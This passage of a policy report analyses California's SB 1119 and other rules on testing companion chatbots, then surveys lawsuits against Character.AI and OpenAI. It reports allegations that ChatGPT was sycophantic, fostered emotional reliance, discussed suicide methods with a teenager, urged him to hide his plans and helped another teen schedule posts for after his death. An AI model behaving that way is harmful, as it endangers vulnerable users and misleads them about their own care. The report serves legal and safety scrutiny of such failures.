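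The company must then take reasonable measures against the risks it has found, and document them. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as passing. A developer could run only single-turn tests, miss any harm that develops over a long conversation, and still produce a document with all the required headings. The law also doesn't require an estimate of how likely or severe each harm is, which is the core of a risk assessment under ISO 14971.

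Much will depend on what counts as a "substantial modification", which the law defines as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Under this law, OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether its April 2025 update was material, and most of the evidence that the change was material came from users after the release. A cautious company would run a short set of behavioural tests on every update to find out which ones need the full assessment.

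### Safeguards that a tester could check

The law is more specific about how chatbots should treat children. It lists 14 behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance, and flattery out of proportion to the context. An assessor could turn this list into a rubric almost word for word. The list doesn't mention delusions, although the item on flattery covers part of that problem.

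By default, the chatbot must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, send no push notifications, and not use past conversations in new ones. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, a company can leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the chatbot's safeguards, for example by preventing the chatbot from returning to risky topics. The law also exempts information necessary for a child's safety, so a crisis detector could still connect warning signs from different days.

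Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the enacted text, an operator that determines a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. A company whose alerts failed, as ChatGPT's did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, might therefore still comply by offering the crisis line. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

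The law requires operators to run only one test with people. By 2028, and every two years afterwards, they must check that representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This test would show if a parental control is hard to find, but not whether a month of conversations leaves teenagers lonelier.

### Audits, publication and penalties

The requirement for independent audits starts later than the one for assessments. An operator must have an audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. It must also have one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This last rule gives the operator a reason not to find an increase, because it would avoid the cost and delay of an audit.

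Auditors will examine whether the company has policies for complying with the law and follows them. They get access to the necessary documents, and their report must describe how the company tested its safeguards. The law doesn't require them to talk to the chatbot or repeat a test. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran 3,000 test conversations without finding out that all of them were too easy.

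SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on a companion law about auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that this law passed the day before SB 1119 was signed, so the version that relies on it should apply. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell these audits. They can't have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. Only the other version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official summary of SB 1119 still mentions this requirement.

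Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. That probably exempts most companies that specialise in companion chatbots, the products most likely to create attachment. These companies still have to do the risk assessment, but no outside auditor has to check it for more than four years.

The public will see a child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit, but not the risk assessment. The attorney general will get a somewhat fuller summary and can request the audit report "for cause", but the report stays confidential. Outside researchers will therefore be able to compare companies' test results only if the companies choose to publish them.

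Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Suppose a company negligently skips the assessment for a chatbot that 100,000 Californian children use. If a court counted all of them as affected, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. But the law doesn't settle which children count as affected, so a court might include only those whom the missing assessment put at risk.

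Families can sue for actual harm if an operator breaks the rules on crisis response, default settings or the chatbot's behaviour. They can't sue under this law over a skipped or botched risk assessment, so only prosecutors can enforce that duty. Families can still sue on other grounds.

### How the bill changed

Lawmakers rewrote the bill substantially over the summer. The table compares the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, with the final law.

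| | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Content | Likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use | Results of any evaluations and a general description of methods |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Access to audits | All reports go to the attorney general, who publishes a yearly overview and gives researchers anonymised data | Summaries go to the attorney general, and full reports only for cause |
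| Sycophancy | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise or flattery |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not available |

The change in timing made the law better at preventing harm, because a company with a yearly assessment could have released a sycophantic update in February and not examined it until December. But the change in content weakened the law, since the June version would have made companies consider vulnerable children and evidence from real use. A better law would have combined the final version's timing with the June version's content.

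A later draft would also have required operators, even those that had completed all their paperwork, to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to minors. Lawmakers removed this duty before the final vote, according to the successive summaries that CalMatters (2026) reproduces.

### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The Chamber's industry coalition argued that children differ too much for anyone to apply the standard for psychological harm. It also feared that publishing internal analyses would make staff less candid and invite lawsuits. TechNet, a technology trade group, added that audits would be expensive and expose confidential information, and would not necessarily make products safer than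 good internal testing would. The American Innovators Network said the costs would fall hardest on startups.

The point about candour is serious because companies already have reasons not to look for harm. Lawmakers responded by keeping the assessments and full audit reports out of public view. This only partly solves the problem, because a plaintiff in another case might still obtain the documents through the courts. Requiring every company to do an assessment probably helps more, since a company that avoids looking now breaks the law.

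TechNet also objected to fixed time limits, arguing that they replace the judgement that a risk assessment is supposed to provide. A two-hour limit could interrupt a 17-year-old's schoolwork without preventing a dangerous reply in the first ten minutes. This is a fair criticism, but the limits don't depend on a company finding faults in its own chatbot, and DelusionEval suggests that some safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. Parents can also raise the limits.

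Supporters replied that companies had chosen to build chatbots that agree with children and should be held responsible for the results. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, argued that parents can't keep up with every new control, so chatbots have to protect children by default. The committee's staff noted that an adult would probably face criminal or civil liability for saying much of the prohibited content to a child. They also rejected the argument that the US Constitution protects whatever a chatbot generates as free speech, though courts haven't settled this yet.

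The bill had little opposition by the end, passing the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), OpenAI backed the checks before release and the independent audits, and praised lawmakers for preserving responsible uses of memory. Gizmodo reports that it is unclear whether Sam Altman's reported outreach to the governor affected the final text. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly in the week before the vote.

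### The earlier Californian bills

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. For users they know are minors, operators must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

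SB 243 doesn't require anyone to test whether the protocol works. An early version included outside audits, but lawmakers replaced them with self-reporting, which led some supporters to withdraw their support, according to a California Legislature analysis. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. This count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if a detector improved or if more users were in distress, and it leaves out everyone the detector missed.

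SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors. The deletion seems to take effect on 1 January 2027, while the replacement rules start on 1 July. If so, children in California will have weaker protection for six months, although the general crisis protocol will remain and companies can keep their existing safeguards.

AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging suicide or violence. Newsom said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

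That concern was reasonable, because testing can't prove that a language model is incapable of a bad reply. A company could have complied with AB 1064 by excluding minors, but might never have been sure of complying in any other way. SB 1119 instead requires reasonable measures. Companies can meet that standard, but it leaves more room for a poor assessment.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure that included risk assessments and audits. Other child safety groups objected to its content and the process. The two organisations dropped the measure, and SB 1119 built on its framework.

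### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients were Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replika and xAI. Replika is Luka's product, so the list arguably contains only 12 companies.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces all 16 of the letter's requests. Several go further than SB 1119, and they cover adults as well as children. The attorneys general asked companies to test for these outputs before release, commit to publishing the results before a rollout, and recall products they couldn't fix. They wanted companies to let independent researchers test systems before release and publish their findings without company approval. They also asked companies to separate safety decisions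 from revenue and to tie managers' performance reviews to safety, which would address the pressures behind OpenAI's April 2025 update.

The letter isn't legally binding, though its signatories can sue under consumer protection law. The companies don't appear to have made any joint public commitment in response. The committee lists steps that Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI took to protect minors, but the dated ones all came between August and October 2025, before the letter. OpenAI has since partly met some of the requests by publishing its Astra test results on launch day and supporting audits for chatbots that children use. Neither step gives outside researchers the right to test an unreleased model and publish bad results.

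### Why the FDA doesn't review most chatbots

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA judges intended use largely by the manufacturer's claims. A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs to show the FDA that the chatbot is safe and effective. OpenAI makes no such claim for ChatGPT, so it doesn't need the FDA's permission, no matter how many people use ChatGPT as a therapist.

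This rule makes sense for a notebook, which shouldn't need a license just because some people write about their depression in it. But it works badly for a chatbot, which replies to the user, because the company can avoid review by promising less while the risk to a suicidal user stays the same. California's definition of a companion chatbot avoids this problem because it is based on what the product can do.

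The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. It then asked about harder cases, in which people could get the chatbot without a prescription, the chatbot made diagnoses itself, or children used it. The meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots.

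The committee only gives advice, and its meeting created no new duty to test. The FDA's guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, still exempts low-risk products that promote things like relaxation or stress management without claiming to treat a disease. California's SB 1119 adds a small incentive to seek review because it will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot was designed for that purpose and federal device and health privacy laws regulate it.

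### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this harm can be psychological. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

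A companion chatbot that threatens to harm itself when a lonely teenager tries to leave might break this rule. Ordinary sycophancy is a harder case, because training on users' ratings can produce it without anyone planning to manipulate users. The ban doesn't prescribe a test before release, so a company has to decide how to check that it complies.

A different part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. When signatories release a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks. The office has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026.

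The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here mainly concerns the strategic manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model could pass an assessment for this, as it could pass Google's tests for manipulation, and still reinforce a user's delusions. The code also lists public mental health among the matters to consider when looking for other systemic risks. A developer with more than a billion users should find it hard to leave that out, but the code doesn't require any particular test for it.

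### China

China's rules deal more directly with emotional reliance. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It required a security assessment when a provider launches a humanlike service or adds humanlike features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The provider would send the report to the provincial branch of the regulator. The assessment would cover how the provider identifies and responds to high-risk users, as well as the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service.

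The thresholds for user numbers, which California lacks, are a good idea because rare crises will become more numerous as a product gains users, even if its code stays the same. The draft also covered adults. But the assessments also serve the state's control of political content, and a regulator that reads all the reports can use them for censorship as well as safety. Other countries could adopt the triggers without the political control.

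The table compares the main rules. The details for China come from the December 2025 draft.

| Rule | Who is covered | What is assessed | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots that allow children | Physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot, from July 2027 | The company, with independent audits from 2029 for larger firms |
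| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Nothing before release; operators report crisis referrals and protocols | Every year from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention receives the reports |
| US medical device law | Makers of products intended to diagnose or treat illness | Safety and effectiveness | Usually before sale | FDA |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Providers and professional users of AI systems | No set assessment | In force since February 2025 | National authorities |
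| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including large-scale manipulation | Before release and as the model changes | AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases |
| China, humanlike AI services | Providers of emotionally interactive services | Security, including the response to users at high risk | At launch, after major changes and at set user numbers | Provincial internet regulators |

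## What do the lawsuits say about testing, and what have courts decided?

Dozens of families and users, and at least nine US states, are suing OpenAI. Many allege that the company released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, but no court appears to have decided whether that is true. Judges have so far dealt mostly with preliminary questions, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product and which court should hear the cases.

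### How poor testing becomes a legal claim

Plaintiffs use poor testing as evidence for other claims, because it is usually not a legal claim in itself. The table gives a simplified account of the main ones, based on California law for private plaintiffs.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | How testing matters | Hardest part of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or its design caused harm and its risks outweigh its benefits | A test can show that a safer design was possible | Whether a safer version would have prevented the harm |
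| Failure to warn | The company knew of a risk, or could have known from the science of the time, and gave no adequate warning | Test results show what the company knew | Whether the user or a parent would have acted on a warning |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | Skipping a cheap test for a foreseeable danger can be careless | Whether a proper test would have led to a change that prevented the harm |
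| Deceptive statements | The company's claims about safety were likely to mislead people | Test results can contradict what the company told the public | Whether the plaintiff lost money because of the claims |

The first claim is a form of strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it was careful. Once a plaintiff shows that a design caused harm, a California court can require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that had weighed them before release, as ISO 14971 requires, would at least have an analysis to present.

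Negligent testing is harder to connect to a death than defective design is. Suppose a jury sees a 90% chance that a proper test would have found the fault and an 80% chance that the company would then have fixed it. It also sees an 80% chance that the fixed version would have replied safely to this user, and an 80% chance that safer replies would have saved him. The chance that all four are true is 46% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and civil plaintiffs have to show that their account is more than 50% likely. A design claim needs only the last two steps, which gives 64%. Judges don't ask juries to do this calculation, but it shows why a case about testing alone would be weak.

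Courts have also often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend heavily on causation and the facts of each case.

It also notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, while strict liability applies to products. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, families can still sue for negligence. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so the quality of its testing would matter more.

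The idea of a design defect is also hard to apply to a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. A developer could argue that it never designed the harmful reply, although it did choose the reward signals, the memory feature and the system prompt, and can compare versions with different choices. Californian courts generally let plaintiffs cite a later improvement as evidence of a defective design, but not of negligence. Families could therefore try to use OpenAI's October 2025 safety update to support a design-defect claim, but not a negligence claim.

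### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI company in the United States.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. In a passage reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it compared the suit to earlier ones about music, films and video games, which courts had dismissed because the public has a right to receive protected speech. It also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to intangible ideas.

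In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in central Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. A missing age check is clearly a design feature, while an opinion in a reply looks more like speech. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it appears in the words of a reply but results from how the company trained the model.

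Conway allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. Character.AI could still raise the issue later in the case. In July 2025 the court refused to let the company appeal early.

Judges must assume the allegations are true when they decide whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling doesn't show how well Character.AI tested its product. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the case, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can follow it but don't have to.

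The free speech question has come up again in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that he later told it that he felt no happiness and that the thought of suicide calmed him. They also allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who fully understood him, discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025, urged him to hide signs of his plans from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

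His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August for damages and for a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. They also make the disputed allegation that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing short.

The family also makes allegations meant to show that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This could be strong evidence that blocking was feasible, but it is weaker evidence that blocking would have helped, since cutting off a suicidal teenager also carries risks.

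The Raines also allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations. They say Adam's use then rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their account, but Adam's condition could also have been getting worse for other reasons. The Raines would also need to show when OpenAI trained or instructed the model to follow the new policy, because the written change would not affect replies until then.

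OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product, though a manufacturer following ISO 14971 would plan for misuse this easy to foresee.

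OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals doesn't contradict the Raines' account, because Transluce found that chatbots can urge someone to get help and supply harmful material in the same reply. Both sides quote selectively from thousands of exchanges, so a jury would need to see far more of the record. An expert could replay Adam's conversations with an older model and a newer one, much as DelusionEval does. That could show whether a different version would have answered more safely, but it couldn't show whether safer answers would have prevented his death.

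The case doesn't appear to have reached trial. Since February 2026 it has been part of a larger proceeding, which the Raines tried to stay out of.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordinating 12 lawsuits from several Californian counties as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). One judge now manages the steps before trial, such as document exchange and arguments that apply to every case. Each plaintiff still has to prove that ChatGPT caused their own loss, because this is not a class action.

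OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines and a bank suing in another case opposed it. They may have objected partly because of the delay, since the Raines had sued before most of the other plaintiffs and the order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. The order also made OpenAI's earlier request for a pause unnecessary.

The petition for coordination alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". It also lists design features that allegedly created psychological dependency, including persistent memory, humanlike empathy and sycophancy. An assessor would recognise most of these as hazards. But Murphy decided only that the cases were complex and had enough in common for one court to manage them together.

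The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December. A central question before Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings.

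Courts in social media cases have disagreed about whether a platform counts as a product. According to National Law Review, a California court dismissed a design claim because it considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court asked whether each disputed feature was a product. The second approach seems better suited to ChatGPT, because a parental control or a crisis detector can fail in ways that testers can measure, whether or not the whole chatbot is legally a product.

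Most of the early cases concern GPT-4o, but one of the newest must concern a later model. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after he died. By then OpenAI was routinely testing how its models handled self-harm, so it can't argue that the tests didn't exist yet. The lawyers can ask what the tests covered and how the model scored. If the allegation about the posts is true, the chatbot treated a warning sign as a practical task, a failure that Transluce also found in recent models.

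OpenAI tried to keep all such claims in the state proceeding, but in April 2026 a federal judge allowed a case over a murder-suicide to run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

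### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

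The states allege that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing, even though whistleblowers and its own staff had warned of dangers. They say it created a false impression of safety through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and app ratings that described ChatGPT as suitable from age 12 or 13. They also say some of its safeguards are easy to get around. Iowa separately challenges how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, but that claim concerns computer security rather than users' mental health.

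A state seeking penalties for misleading statements usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It still has to identify statements specific enough to be false. "We care about safety" would be difficult to disprove, but a tester can check a claim that parents will receive an alert. A week before the states sued, the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that such alerts had failed on more than a dozen new accounts.

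As with US medical device law, a company can reduce its exposure to such suits by promising less, but the duty to assess in SB 1119 doesn't depend on what the company promises.

The states want court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it would keep working with experts and the states. These measures may affect what a court orders, but they don't show whether OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate.

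Florida had sued OpenAI in June over similar safety concerns, so courts in at least nine states may consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions. The financial stakes are large. The October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

### What the cases have revealed about testing

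So far, documents disclosed in these lawsuits appear to have added little to what the public knows about testing. The Raines' allegations about GPT-4o rely heavily on OpenAI's publications and press reports. The most detailed account of how the April 2025 update passed review came from OpenAI and employees who spoke to journalists.

The lawsuits could still produce important evidence. The plaintiffs can ask for records of the mental health testing that OpenAI told the court GPT-4o had passed, the Slack messages in which staff discussed sycophancy, and records of who approved each release.

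The public may not see these records, because courts often let companies keep internal documents confidential while the parties prepare a case. Settlements can also end a case before a trial makes the evidence public, as happened with Character.AI. A family may have good reasons to settle, including avoiding years of litigation about their child's death, but researchers and other companies would then not learn which tests the developer ran or why those tests missed the problem.
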